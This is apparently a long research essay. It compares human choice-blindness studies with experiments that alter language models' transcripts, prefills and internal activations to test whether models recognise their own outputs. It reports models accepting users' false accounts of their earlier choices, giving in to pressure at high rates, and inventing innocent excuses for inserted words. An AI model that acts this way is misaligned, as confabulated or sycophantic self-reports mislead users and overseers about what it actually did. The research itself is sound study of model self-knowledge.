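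Editing the transcript is most like handing someone the wrong photograph. Making a false claim about the text is more like telling a participant that she chose the dark-haired woman while she is still holding the blond woman's picture. Nothing in the choice blindness experiments corresponds to changing the network's numbers, although the electrical stimulation that gave Fried's patients an urge to move is fairly similar.

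In these experiments, "accepts", "flags" and "disowns" describe only the text a model produces. The most capable models tested were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, and some of the others date from 2024. All of them are less capable than the best models available in October 2026, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems.

### A false claim about an intact transcript

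Besides studying fifty human raters, Wu tested fifteen language models from eight developers. Each model read 200 pairs of chatbot answers, picked the better answer in each pair and explained why. The user's next message misstated the choice in a friendly tone. If the model had picked B, the message began "Great, so you preferred Response A" and asked what made A stronger. The model's real choice and its reasons stayed in the transcript. As a control, Wu sent the same message with the correct letter.

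Nine of the fifteen models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5 per cent of trials. The other six accepted it in 4.1 to 33 per cent of trials.

When a model accepted the false claim, it could sound much like a person defending the wrong card. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 corrected 99 of 100 false claims. In the remaining case, it had picked B because B at least tried to steer the discussion towards a solution, and had called A unhelpful and repetitive. After the user said it had chosen A, the model praised A as focused, clear and relevant.

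Most of the models did far better than the human raters, who objected to only 9 per cent of swaps. But the comparison is unfair because the models, unlike the raters, still had access to both answers and to their own choice and reasons.

Wu then made the test harder by having the models reply with only a letter, without reasons. Acceptance rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, including DeepSeek-R1, where it went from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. One model changed in the opposite direction, and six still rejected nearly every false claim. According to the paper's abstract, removing the reasoning causes acceptance to surge from near zero to over 50 per cent, which makes DeepSeek-R1's result sound typical.

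Wu concludes that the models detect false claims by shallow text matching, not by genuine self-monitoring. A model can reject a false claim just by looking up the letter it gave, so a correct objection is evidence only that it used the transcript. But DeepSeek-R1's letter was still in the transcript when it accepted the false claim, so a missing record can't explain the rise in acceptance.

Models may accept a misstatement of their choice out of deference. In another condition, Wu stated the model's choice correctly but pressed the model to change it. Among the thirteen models with usable results, the median rate of giving in was 91.4 per cent. A model that gives in so easily might also go along with a user who misstates its choice.

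Wu's question also makes it hard to tell whether a model has misreported its earlier choice or changed it. Wu asks what makes Response A stronger, so a model that now replies "Choice: A" may be giving a new verdict rather than a false account of its old one. Asking "Which letter did you give in your first reply?" would distinguish the two.

### A choice that was never made

The transcript in Wu's experiment recorded what the model had picked, but there is no such record when a user asks a model to keep its choice secret. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) gave two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them, "Secretly choose one of them. Do not reveal it. Respond only with DONE." After the models replied "DONE", Shkolnikov asked which option they had chosen. They named one, but across many runs their answers were spread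 over all ten.

These answers can't have been reports of an earlier choice. If one run ends with "3" and another with "7", their transcripts are still identical until the final answer, and the model computes the same internal state from the same transcript. So nothing in the model before then could have represented 3 in one run and 7 in the other. The difference arose only when the sampling step picked the last answer. The model may have been biased towards some numbers from the start, but the bias was the same in every run.

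The models could keep to a choice once they had one. When Shkolnikov added the line "Your secret choice for this game is index 8" to the transcript, the models assigned that option about 99.9 per cent of the probability. Shkolnikov also let the sampling step pick an option and then put it in the transcript. The models' later answers matched that option about 99 per cent of the time, and when they explained the choice, they gave reasons for whichever option had been sampled.

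A model that writes private reasoning before it replies could choose a number in that reasoning, but the reasoning would then be part of its transcript. Anyone who wants to swap a model's choice therefore has to make sure the model has made one.

### Replacing the model's answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) describe an experiment that closely resembles the card trick in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. They asked a model which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task easy enough for it to get right every time. They then left the model's answer in the transcript in some trials and replaced it with the wrong one in others. In a second message, they referred to the answer as the model's own, sometimes added advice that supposedly came from another model, and asked for a final answer.

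Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model changed the answer shown in its turn 74.5 per cent of the time when that answer was planted and 8.8 per cent of the time when it was the model's own. The model therefore did not simply copy whatever answer appeared there.

But changing an answer is different from noticing that someone has tampered with it. If a model's turn has been altered to read "My answer is a", and the model processes the question again and answers "b", it may only be correcting a mistake, as it would if the mistake were its own. Many speakers in the headset experiment likewise corrected a word they had never said.

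A model has less to check the transcript against when a question is harder. In their main experiment, Kumaran and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B to pick the correct latitude of a city from two options. When they asked again, they either left its first answer in the transcript or replaced it with "xx". The model changed its answer in 13.1 per cent of trials when the first answer was visible and in 32.5 per cent when it was hidden. It never changed its answer when the first answer was visible and it received no advice.

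In another version of the experiment, the researchers told the model that the first answer came from a different model. It then changed the answer about equally often whether the answer was visible (33.2 per cent) or hidden (31.3 per cent). Seeing the answer influenced the model only when the researchers presented it as the model's own.

Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to a drive for self-consistency, and compare it with people's tendency to favour options they have already chosen. Their control usefully separates the effect of seeing an answer from the effect of owning it, but it does not show that the model recognised its answer. The answer was a single letter, which has no style to recognise. In both versions the message was labelled to show whose answer it was, and the model treated the answer as its own or not according to that label.

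The wrong answers were to easy questions, and the label varied only on hard ones, so the experiments do not show how strongly a model would stand by a planted answer it could not easily check.

### Can a model tell that it did not write something?

Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of whether models can identify tampering, in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*. They wrote 1,527 questions about harmless preferences, such as whether the model would choose indie or blockbuster games. To establish preferences they could then contradict, they asked each question in seven wordings and kept only those to which a model always gave the same answer.

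The researchers then put text into the model's turn in one of three places. With models that write out reasoning before they answer, they inserted altered reasoning that broke off mid-sentence. In other trials, they wrote about the first 25 words of the answer. In the version most like choice blindness, they replaced the model's whole answer with one that favoured the other option. The user then said "Got it" and asked for one final answer.

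To test detection, the researchers asked the model afterwards whether any of its earlier text had come from someone else, and it had to reply "me" or "not me". They also recorded whether the model's final answer moved away from the option that the inserted text favoured.

Claude Opus 4.5 flagged between 9 and 35 per cent of the insertions that opposed its preference, and it never flagged text that was really its own. It did best on altered reasoning and worst when the researchers had replaced a whole answer. Wang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of altered texts that a model flags and the share of unaltered texts that it correctly leaves alone. For altered reasoning this comes to

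(35% + 100%) / 2 ≈ 68%,

where guessing would give 50 per cent. The figure makes detection sound more reliable than it was, since the model still missed about two-thirds of the altered reasoning. With the strongest prompting the researchers tried, however, it caught 95 per cent. What a model reports when asked a short question may therefore say little about what it could detect.

Claude Opus 4.5 often flagged the inserted text without moving away from it, or moved away from it without flagging it. The table shows how often this happened.

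| What the researchers altered | Flagged the text but followed it | Moved away from the text without flagging it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | 11% | 25% |
| Opening words of the answer | 28% | 12% |
| Whole earlier answer | 4% | 28% |

The last column resembles what some human raters did when they missed a swap but gave reasons that fitted their original answer. This suggests that those people remembered something about their choice. A model could do the same without memory, because the researchers had kept only questions to which it gave a stable answer, and it could reach that answer again by answering the question afresh. The participants whom Sagana and colleagues asked to recall their ratings may also have made the judgement again instead of remembering it.

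In further tests, a mismatch in style mainly affected whether the model flagged the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affected whether it moved away. This suggests that the two behaviours depend on different cues, and that the model identifies foreign text partly by its style.

Relying on such cues can mislead a model. Wang and colleagues also gave models records of long software-repair tasks and asked whether they had written the assistant's turns. Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost every time, even for most of its own successful work. GPT-5.2 and some Gemini models were more likely to claim work that had succeeded than work that had failed. The researchers found that their software had added hidden formatting tags to some messages. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags when explaining its verdict, and removing them substantially changed how often models said "not me".

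A similar problem may affect the results for altered reasoning. Anthropic does not let outsiders write in Claude's reasoning, so the researchers put the altered reasoning in a marked block inside the visible answer. This unusual placement may have made it easier to flag.

Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?* that four open models were only modestly better than chance at detecting altered reasoning. They were no better at detecting changes to their own reasoning than to another model's.

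### Surprisal and entropy

Asking a model whether someone altered its text suggests that tampering is possible. Researchers can instead look for a change in its predictions, much as Grassi and colleagues looked for signs of surprise in people's pupils. Researchers use two measures of this change.

Surprisal measures how unexpected a particular token was. If a model gave the token x_t a probability of p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), its surprisal is

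s_t = −ln p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}).

A token that was certain to come next has a surprisal of zero, and less probable tokens have higher values. In the cat example, the model gave "Felix" a probability of 45 per cent, so its surprisal is −ln 0.45, or about 0.80. "Otto", at 55 per cent, has a surprisal of about 0.60. The unit is the nat, because the formula uses natural logarithms.

Entropy measures how uncertain the model is before the next token arrives:

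H_t = −Σ p(x) ln p(x),

where the sum runs over every token x that could come next. This is the average surprisal to expect if the sampling step follows the model's probabilities. For the two cat names, it is about 0.69 nats. If the model had given "Otto" a probability of 99 per cent, it would be only about 0.06.

Neither measure implies that the model feels surprised or unsure. They describe the probabilities it computes.

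### One wrong word, over and over

Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, used both measures on 19 open models. Each model answered 100 simple factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is. Whenever the model wrote "the", a program replaced that word with an unrelated one, such as "scarf" or "canoe", and the model continued from the altered text. Cetoli ran every question with 100 different replacement words and with the phrase "Mandela effect", a name for false memories that many people share, which made 10,100 trials for each model. Cetoli did not tell the models to look out for anything.

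Three of the 19 models then judged every reply, including their own, and Cetoli used the majority judgment. A reply could receive several labels.

| Judges' label | Share of replies, from lowest model to highest |
|---|---|
| Remarks that a word is odd or out of place | 1–46% |
| Still gives the correct answer | 12–48% |
| Becomes incoherent or repetitive, or fixates on the word | 62–97% |
| States that one word has replaced another | 0–1.3% |

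Across all the models, under 0.1 per cent of replies said that a word had been substituted. When a model did remark on the odd word, it usually gave an innocent explanation. When "rowboat" appeared in one Qwen model's answer about how many days there are in a week, the model said it had meant to write "That's all!" and added "My mistake!" A Gemma model explained an inserted "scarf" by saying it had been trying to be playful. Another model blamed a typo in the user's question, although the question did not contain the odd word.

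The Qwen model apologized for "rowboat" much as people in the headset experiment said "I mean grey". Both took an inserted word for their own slip. But the people who said "I mean grey" were right about what they had meant to say. The Qwen model had produced "the" where "rowboat" was inserted, so it was wrong about having made a slip and probably also about what it would otherwise have written.

The low rate of correct explanations results partly from the procedure. A model that tries to explain what went wrong will usually need the word "the", which the program also replaces. One reply came out as "Lantern is replaced with lantern". Cetoli reduced this problem by leaving "the" unchanged directly after a quotation mark, but this only helps a model that quotes the word.

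To measure the effect on the models' predictions, Cetoli took the average surprisal of the eight tokens after each replacement, leaving out the inserted word itself. He then subtracted the average surprisal of all the tokens in an unaltered answer to the same question. The result was positive for all 19 models and ranged from 0.06 to 0.54 nats. Because surprisal is a logarithm, a rise of 0.54 means that the typical probability of a token fell to

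e^(−0.54) ≈ 0.58

of its normal level. With a rise of 0.06, it fell only to 0.94. Entropy also rose in every model.

The models whose predictions changed most were not the ones that commented most often. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise in surprisal but remarked on the out-of-place word in 13 per cent of its replies, while Qwen2.5-14B, whose surprisal rose by only 0.18, did so in 46 per cent.

Cetoli describes this as a gap between what a model registers internally and what it can report. The gap is real, but the rise in surprisal doesn't show that the model was monitoring its own output. A sentence such as "Canberra is scarf capital of Australia" is hard to continue whoever wrote it. In the benchmark, the altered sentence never appears in the user's message, and the model is never told that somebody else wrote it. Cetoli compares altered replies only with clean ones, so he can't separate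 the effect of tampering with a model's own words from the effect of giving it garbled text. Labelling who wrote the text, as Kumaran and colleagues did, would help.

The clean reply is also an imperfect baseline. After the first replacement, the rest of the answer may differ, so the eight tokens after a swap have no exact counterpart in the clean reply. Cetoli says a more thorough test would compare the altered text with what the model would have written next at the same point.

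### Own text and other models' text

Researchers can test whether authorship makes a difference by giving a model normal text by several authors, including itself. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five language models answer the same twenty prompts, then measured each model's entropy as it processed all the answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's answers.

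Unusually predictable text from one model does not explain this result. If Llama's answers had simply been easier to continue, every model should have had its lowest entropy on them. Llama's entropy was also lower for its own text than for the other models' text when the researchers put its answers in the user's turn or presented them without turn markers, so the effect did not depend entirely on how the text was labeled. The difference was largest, though, when the text appeared in the model's own turn.

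The difference was roughly zero in models with about 2 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. In models with about 70 billion, it was between 0.1 and 0.4 nats. It also depended on training. In one series of models, the version that had only learned to predict text showed almost no difference. A difference appeared after further training on example answers, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on pairs of answers, with one marked as better, then extended it to text outside that turn.

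G. and Lindsey call this implicit recognition, since the model's predictions differ depending on whether it wrote the text, without its saying so. They trace part of the effect to surprisal. To do this, they took a fixed piece of text, added one more token that was more or less likely, and measured how the model's entropy changed. The results roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β.

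Here H is the entropy before the new token, H′ is the entropy after it, and S is the new token's surprisal. H is also the expected surprisal, so S − H is how much more surprising the token was than expected. The positive number a measures how strongly this affects the model's uncertainty about what comes next. If H is 0.5, the first term is zero when S is 0.5 and equals a when S is 1.0, in which case entropy rises.

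The constant β was close to zero for ordinary web text. In a chat it was strongly negative, so entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

The researchers also found patterns of activity inside the network that tracked the surprisal of the latest token. Pushing the activity towards the pattern for a surprising token raised the model's entropy, and pushing it towards the pattern for an unsurprising one lowered it. So surprisal helps cause the change in entropy.

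A model tends to write tokens that it considers likely. If likely tokens make its next predictions more confident, it will process its own text with less uncertainty even if nothing in the network represents the text as its own. Similarly, someone rereading an anonymous essay she wrote years ago may find it easy to follow because it uses her favourite phrases, without realising that it is hers. The experiment shows that a model's predictions are sensitive to who wrote the text, but "recognition" may be too strong a word for that.

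### Adding a thought before the word

The interventions so far change the transcript or what a user says about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) instead changed the activity inside the network, a method he calls concept injection.

To inject the concept of bread, Lindsey first records the network's activity, a long list of numbers, when a prompt brings up bread. He subtracts the average activity for many other words, which leaves a pattern characteristic of bread. He can then add this pattern to the network's activity while the network processes unrelated text. The effect depends on the strength of the pattern and the layer where he adds it.

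In one experiment, Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then filled in the model's reply himself with a random word, such as "bread", and asked whether the model had meant to say that or whether it was an accident. Claude Opus 4.1 usually said it was an accident.

Lindsey repeated the test but injected the concept of bread while the model processed the original sentence, before the prefilled word. The model disowned "bread" less often and sometimes made up a reason why the word had come to mind. In one case, it gave such a reason and then backed away from it as too strange.

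Lindsey tested fifty pairs of sentences and words, with several controls. Injecting a concept unrelated to the word did not have the same effect. Neither did injecting the matching concept after the prefill, while the model processed the question about it. He also checked whether the model could still copy out the original sentence, in case the injection had garbled its input.

The results closely resemble Wegner and Wheatley's. Students in their experiment gave higher ratings of intention when they heard "swan" shortly before the cursor stopped at a swan than when they heard it just afterwards. In both experiments, someone else had produced the act, and a well-timed thought made the person or model more likely to claim it.

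Lindsey's results show that a model's judgment about its own text can depend on more than the words in the transcript, since the transcript was the same with and without the injection. Lindsey describes two possibilities for what else it depends on. The model might use a stored trace of what it was about to say, which he calls its intention, or it might go back to the sentence and work out afresh what it would have said. The controls don't rule out the second possibility, because the injection altered the stored activity for the sentence itself, so a model that went back to it would also find the concept of bread there.

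Lindsey stresses that these abilities are highly unreliable. In another experiment, he told models that he might inject a thought and asked whether they noticed one. Even with the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept only about 20 per cent of the time. The layer of the network that worked best in that experiment was different from the one involved in detecting prefills, so the two abilities probably have different mechanisms.

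Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, showed the strongest effects, but the other models' results did not improve steadily with capability. Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model, has a habit of disowning its own software work, so newer models are not necessarily more accurate about what they wrote.

### Swapping the stored activity

G. and Lindsey used a related method, activity patching, which copies activity from one run of a model into another. They used pairs of prompts in which one was open, such as "Think of a food and explain why you find it interesting", and the other named a topic, such as "Describe haggis and explain why you find it interesting".

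When the researchers ran each open prompt fifty times, the fully trained version of Llama-3.1-70B wrote about the same topic much more often than the version that had only learned to predict text. This suggests that the prompt had largely determined the fully trained version's topic before it produced a word.

They then prefilled the model's answer to the open prompt with "Haggis is". The trained model's entropy over the rest of the answer was higher than when the same words followed the prompt about haggis, while the untrained version's was lower. If "Haggis is" were just an odd reply to the open prompt, one might expect higher entropy in both. G. and Lindsey think the trained model's entropy rose because the prefill conflicted with the topic it was going to write about.

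For the patching experiment, they told the model to answer the prompt and then report whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. They focused on food, sport, chemical elements, art forms and technology, five subjects in which short prefills reliably led the model to say yes. Without patching, the model gave the verdict "prefilled" a probability between 0.56 and 0.99. These figures leave out three other subjects, so they overstate how well the model detects prefills in general.

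The software stores intermediate results as the model processes a prompt. The patch replaced the results for "Think of a food" with those for "Describe haggis". The researchers left the text of the prompt and the answer that began "Haggis is" unchanged. With the patch, the probability of "prefilled" fell below 0.01 in four of the five subjects and to 0.16 in the fifth, chemical elements.

The reverse also worked. The researchers let the model answer the open prompt freely, so it correctly reported no prefill, and then swapped in the stored results for haggis. In all eight subjects, they could make it report a prefill that had never happened if they applied the patch at the right moment.

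The patch could come as late as when the model began to assess its answer. By then the model had finished writing, so the patch could not have changed how it processed the answer. The verdict must have depended on a comparison the network made at the end between its stored results for the prompt and the answer in the transcript.

G. and Lindsey take the stored results to contain the model's intention to write about a particular topic, but those results also contain the user's request. After the patch, the network has results from a prompt that asked for haggis, so an answer about haggis fits what the user seems to have asked for. In the reverse case, the request is for haggis but the answer is about something else. The model could reach all these verdicts by checking whether the answer fits the question, without any record of what it had intended.

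A better test of this would be to inject the concept of haggis into the stored results for "Think of a food", without changing the request, and see whether the model still disowned "Haggis is". Comparing two runs of the same open prompt, one where the model went on to write about haggis and one where it wrote about pizza, can't settle the question. As Shkolnikov's argument implies, the stored results for the prompt are the same in both runs, so any intention they contain is one that the prompt produces every time.

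G. and Lindsey also asked whether these explicit verdicts come from the same mechanism as the lower entropy on a model's own text. They had already mapped the patterns of activity that track surprisal and entropy, so they split the patch's effect into the part along those patterns and the remainder. Applying only the first part left the verdict unchanged, while applying only the remainder changed it as much as the full patch did.

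An unfamiliar text can therefore change a model's predictions through one mechanism, while the model's report about who wrote the text depends on another. This could help explain why the models in Cetoli's benchmark whose predictions changed most were not the ones that commented most. Similarly, when the screen hid a wrong keystroke, skilled typists' fingers slowed after it, but their reports matched what the screen showed.

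## Do the human findings weaken the contrast with language models?

In the strongest version of the contrast, a person's intention partly determines what they are doing, and they can know what they are doing through that intention. If a man means to ask for the salt but says "pepper", his intention makes "pepper" the wrong word. If someone changes "salt" to "pepper" in a language model's transcript and then asks the model what it wrote, the model has only the altered text to go by, and no intention that would make "pepper" wrong.

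*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* defends the related view that probabilities learned from data fully describe how a language model operates, and that its outputs are not "owned as commitments". The paper is about moral responsibility, which requires more than claiming words as one's own.

The contrast depends on the claims that people have a non-observational source of knowledge about what they are doing and that language models have none. The human experiments bear only on the claim about people. The contrast would also fail if models had some source of this knowledge other than the transcript, even if people did well in the experiments.

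To test the claim about models, researchers need an equivalent of knowing without looking. Lindsey proposes a condition he calls internality, which requires an internal state to affect the model's description of it without going through the text the model has produced. A model that notices it has been writing strangely and concludes that someone has tampered with it does not meet this condition. Lindsey also requires the description to be accurate, to depend on the state it describes, and to come from the model's recognising that state rather than directly from the state itself. He says his experiments do not show this recognition directly.

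The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes other evidence about the claim as mixed. Binder and colleagues found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. But Song and colleagues found that a model's judgements about grammar matched the probabilities it gave to the same sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. Neither group asked a model what it had just said.

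### Six cases side by side

The table compares three human cases with three model cases. Its last column lists signs that an alteration or a real error had an effect that the person or model did not report.

| Case | What the experimenter altered | What else there was to go on | What the person or model reported | What registered without a report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped card | The photograph handed over | Memory of the choice | Usually accepted it and gave reasons | Wider pupils in some computer versions; reasons that fit the original |
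| Exchanged spoken word | The word in the headset | The intention, and the feeling of speaking | Often a slip, or the word heard | Not measured |
| Altered typing | The word on the screen | The intention, and the finger movements | What the screen showed | Slowing after real errors only |
| False claim to a model | The user's account of its choice | The real choice, still in the transcript | Most models corrected it; some often accepted it | Not measured |
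| Edited transcript | The model's earlier answer | The question, which it could answer again | Claude Opus 4.5 seldom flagged it | A return to its usual preference |
| Prefill with injected concept | The answer, and the activity before it | The original sentence | Disowned the word less often | Not measured |

The main difference between the cases is what remains of the original choice. A participant who receives the wrong photograph still has whatever memory she formed when she chose. When researchers replace a model's answer, the network processes the new text in place of the old and retains nothing of the answer it gave. It may still compute that the planted answer is unlike what it would normally write.

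This is one reason not to compare detection rates between rows. Another is that the rates depend on what researchers ask. Wang and colleagues took existing conversations and replaced one of the assistant's turns. When they asked models about tampering, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with a score of 0.80, which means it would rate a replaced turn as more suspicious than an original one about 80 per cent of the time. When the researchers only asked models to continue the conversation, the models almost never mentioned the replacement. Johansson and colleagues likewise found few retrospective detections until they told people about the trick.

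The people and models also faced different tests. A person who catches one swap watches for the next, while a model usually starts each trial with a new transcript. Wang and colleagues kept only questions on which a model had a stable preference, but nobody screened participants' preferences between faces this way. That matters because Wu found that models accepted a false claim more readily when their original preference was weak. A change from "grey" to "green" is also much harder to catch than a stray "rowboat". Comparisons within a row are safer, such as comparing how typists respond to real and inserted errors.

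### Both read a record and explain it

One could argue that the human findings remove the contrast between people and language models, because the participant explains the card she is handed just as the model explains the "Otto" that appears in its turn. On this view, people explain their ordinary choices in the same way.

Carruthers supplies the part of this argument about people, and Comsa and Shanahan (2025) come close to supplying the part about language models in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* They adopt a "lightweight" idea of introspection, on which a system interprets its own behaviour using whatever understanding of minds it applies to others. They cite Nisbett and Wilson and the text analysis by Johansson and colleagues among the work that casts doubt on privileged access in people, but they take no stand on how people introspect.

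Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a more specific likeness between people and models. Using two large open models, they repeated Lindsey's test of whether models detect an injected thought. Across 821 concepts, up to 54 per cent of Qwen's usable replies reported an injection, depending on the layer, but at most 14 per cent named the right concept. Of the wrong concepts named, 75 per cent were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people: something in the system detects that its processing is unusual, and the system then makes up a cause.

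That supports similar doubts about people's explanations and models' explanations, but not the idea that models only read a record. In another condition, the researchers wrote the concept word into the model's turn, so it answered "Bread" where it would normally have said "Ok". Without an injection, neither model ever claimed to detect an injected thought, even with the odd word in the transcript. Changing the network's activity often did produce that claim.

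The human half of the argument has a similar problem, because people drew on something other than the record when they made the remark about the smile and the correction "I mean grey". Carruthers can treat these memories and intentions as more evidence for people to interpret, but then people are not doing the same thing as the model with the edited transcript. The argument is more convincing about people's knowledge of why they acted than about their knowledge of what they did.

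### Both combine a record with an inner trace

A more moderate view is that people and models differ only in degree. On the cue-combination account, people weigh several sources of evidence, and Lindsey's "bread" experiment suggests that models can also use more than the transcript. If both weigh a record against an inner trace, they differ in how reliable the trace is and how much weight they give it.

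Lindsey's definition allows for this, because under it a system can be introspectively aware of only some parts of its state, and only in some situations. G. and Lindsey suggest how a model might move along the scale. A model trained only to predict text never deals with the consequences of its own output. They describe it as a simulator, which can continue any character's words without being that character. Further training concentrates on one character, the assistant, and they argue that this moves the model towards "enaction", in which its internal states determine what it writes and its own words become its next input.

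Models can also resemble the typists, whose fingers registered errors that the typists didn't report. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected concepts into a Qwen model, which by default denied that anything had happened. The researchers then applied the network's final step to its intermediate results, to see what answer those results favoured. Signs of detection were clear in the middle layers but faded in the last few. When the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, with only 0.6 per cent more false alarms. A signal in the middle of a network is not evidence that the model was hiding what it knew, so these results don't show that its default denial was like the silence of a participant who notices a swap.

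Anscombe would object that an inner trace is one more thing to observe, like a tingle from which a man learns that his knee is bent. A model that read a pattern in its own activity to find out what it was about to write would also be observing itself. On this objection, adding private evidence to public evidence never produces practical knowledge, so the apparent difference in degree is one of kind.

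A defender of the moderate view can point to Schwenkler's man at the pump, whose gauge both informs and guides him. If the state behind a model's report also guided its writing, and corrected the text when it went off course, the model would be using that state much as the man uses his gauge. Claude Opus 4.5 moved away from planted answers, but that doesn't show that such a state guided it, since it could have answered the questions from scratch.

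### The failures come after the act

Someone can also accept all the human findings and deny that they affect the contrast. *Anscombe on ‘Practical Knowledge’* (2010) describes Anscombe's claim as about how an agent "characteristically" knows what he is doing, and a few contrived exceptions don't refute a claim about what is characteristic. In the photograph experiment, the participant has already finished choosing when the wrong card arrives. Özaltun quotes McDowell as saying that practical knowledge must be true, so a false report is never an example of it.

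This defends the claim about people, but the contrast also depends on the claim about models, which Daria Zakharova defends on separate grounds. She argues that current models lack the psychological continuity that self-knowledge requires, and that their reports about themselves rest on public text, which could equally support a judgement about another system. A person who feels a pain can't be mistaken about whose it is, but a person who learns of a pain from a diary can be, because the diary may not be hers. On Zakharova's view, a model is always in the diary reader's position.

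But people can also misidentify who acted, as a student may when partly claiming a stop that the accomplice forced. The risk comes from relying on a certain kind of evidence, so anyone who relies on it faces that risk. Zakharova's argument therefore applies to models only to the extent that they have only public text to go on, and Lindsey's injection experiment gives some reason to think they have other evidence.

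Some human failures also happened during the act, since speakers heard the wrong word as they spoke. More importantly, this position compares a person who is acting with a model that is looking back, when the fair comparison is with a model halfway through a sentence. Before the trained version of Llama wrote a word about its chosen food, the prompt had often largely determined which food it would choose.

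How much a model could intend in advance depends on its probabilities. In the cat example, where the sampling step picked the slightly less likely name, nothing in the network beforehand could have been an intention to write "Felix" in particular. If the probability of "Felix" had been 99 per cent, there would at least have been a state that reliably led to the word. A woman who likes two faces equally may not have settled on either until she points, but she does the pointing herself, whereas the draw happens outside the network. Even if the sampling step counts as part of the system, the system still wouldn't know the result in advance. The contrast is therefore most secure for close choices. People may also be most likely to let an experimenter swap these choices, since Grassi and colleagues' participants were less likely to object when they had been unsure.

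### Consulting an intention or predicting an answer

G. and Lindsey's model compared its answer with stored activity, which they describe as an intention. That activity could also be a prediction of what the model would say, or just a trace of what the user asked for.

A man who says "I'll cry at the wedding" is making a prediction, while a man who says "I'll give a speech at the wedding" is normally stating an intention. If neither thing happens, the first man was wrong about himself and the second failed to do what he said he would. A language model's probabilities can be predictions, and they can also guide what it does, as intentions do. When the model processes someone else's text, its probability for "haggis" is a prediction of the next word. When it writes, that probability is also the chance that it will produce "haggis" next.

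*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as a model's internal reasoning about its own policy, the way it turns inputs into likely outputs. It reports that leading models have privileged access to their policies. By that definition, a model introspects when it correctly works out what it would say. But a man can predict from years of lunches that he will order the fish without yet ordering it, and his wife can make the same prediction. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues more generally that a model might pass tests of introspection in ways very unlike what people mean by the word.

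Philosophers who ask whether models have intentions therefore look at what their internal states do. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* considers both a model's internal representations and its dispositions to act. In *#26 Iwan Williams*, an episode of the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, Williams discusses whether models have representations that resemble intentions rather than beliefs, including whether those representations have a directive function. When a state with that function conflicts with the text, the model should tend to bring the text back into line with the state, as it would with an intention. A state that simply changes to fit the text is working like a prediction revised in light of new evidence.

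When the sampling step picks an option and a model then explains it, the explanation follows the option in the text. Shkolnikov points out that such an explanation can justify the choice without showing what caused it. When he gave the models both a secret choice and a reason for it in advance, they later reported the reason he had supplied. So models can keep to a reason, but in this case the reason was already in the text.

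The same doubt applies to people looking back on what they did. A speaker who says "I mean grey" may remember her intention, or she may remember seeing grey print and infer what she must have meant. Velleman holds that an intention is itself a belief, so he would question whether intention and prediction are alternatives. The doubt is weakest while someone is still acting. A teacher halfway through writing the date can say what she is writing and make her statement true by carrying on.

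### An experiment to separate the three positions

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that behaviour alone can't establish strong claims about introspection, because a model may be responding to superficial cues. An experiment to separate the three positions would have to vary the text, its authorship label and the inner trace independently.

Researchers could give a model an open-ended request many times, such as "Think of a food and say why you find it interesting", and collect its answers. Suppose it writes about haggis and pizza equally often. The researchers place one of these answers in a new transcript and tell the model either that it wrote the answer or that another model did. As the network processes the request, they inject the pattern for haggis, for pizza or for something unrelated. Finally, they ask the model whether whoever wrote the answer meant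 to pick that food or picked it by accident.

Every answer comes from the same model, so the model can't detect a swapped answer by its style. Wang and colleagues found that Claude models flagged altered reasoning much more often after a different model had reworded it. The two answers are also equally common, so the model can't identify the swapped one as unlikely.

The important quantity is how much the trace affects the model's verdict under each label. Let M be the percentage of "accident" verdicts when the injected food matches the answer, and N the percentage when the researchers inject the other food. Then

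D = (N_own − M_own) − (N_other − M_other).

Suppose that, for answers labelled as the model's own, "accident" verdicts rise from 30 per cent when the matching food is injected to 70 per cent when the other food is injected. For answers labelled as another's, they rise from 50 to 60 per cent. D is then 40 − 10, or 30 percentage points, so the trace matters more when the model is judging what it takes to be its own act. If both differences are zero, the model is relying on the text and the label. If they are equal but above zero, activity related to haggis makes any answer about haggis seem deliberate to the model, whoever wrote it.

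Lederman and Mahowald's controls show why the second label is necessary. At many layers, injecting a concept made Qwen answer yes as often when they asked whether *another* model had received an injected thought as when they asked about Qwen itself. Even at one of the layers that passed this test, Qwen answered in 29 per cent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. The researchers would therefore also need questions whose answer is plainly no.

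An injection might also produce the report directly, without the model checking anything. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) discusses this problem, called causal bypassing, and relays an argument that asking whether an injection took place is a good safeguard, because the pattern for a concept has no direct connection to the idea of having been injected. The pattern for haggis has no obvious connection to "meant" or "accident" either.

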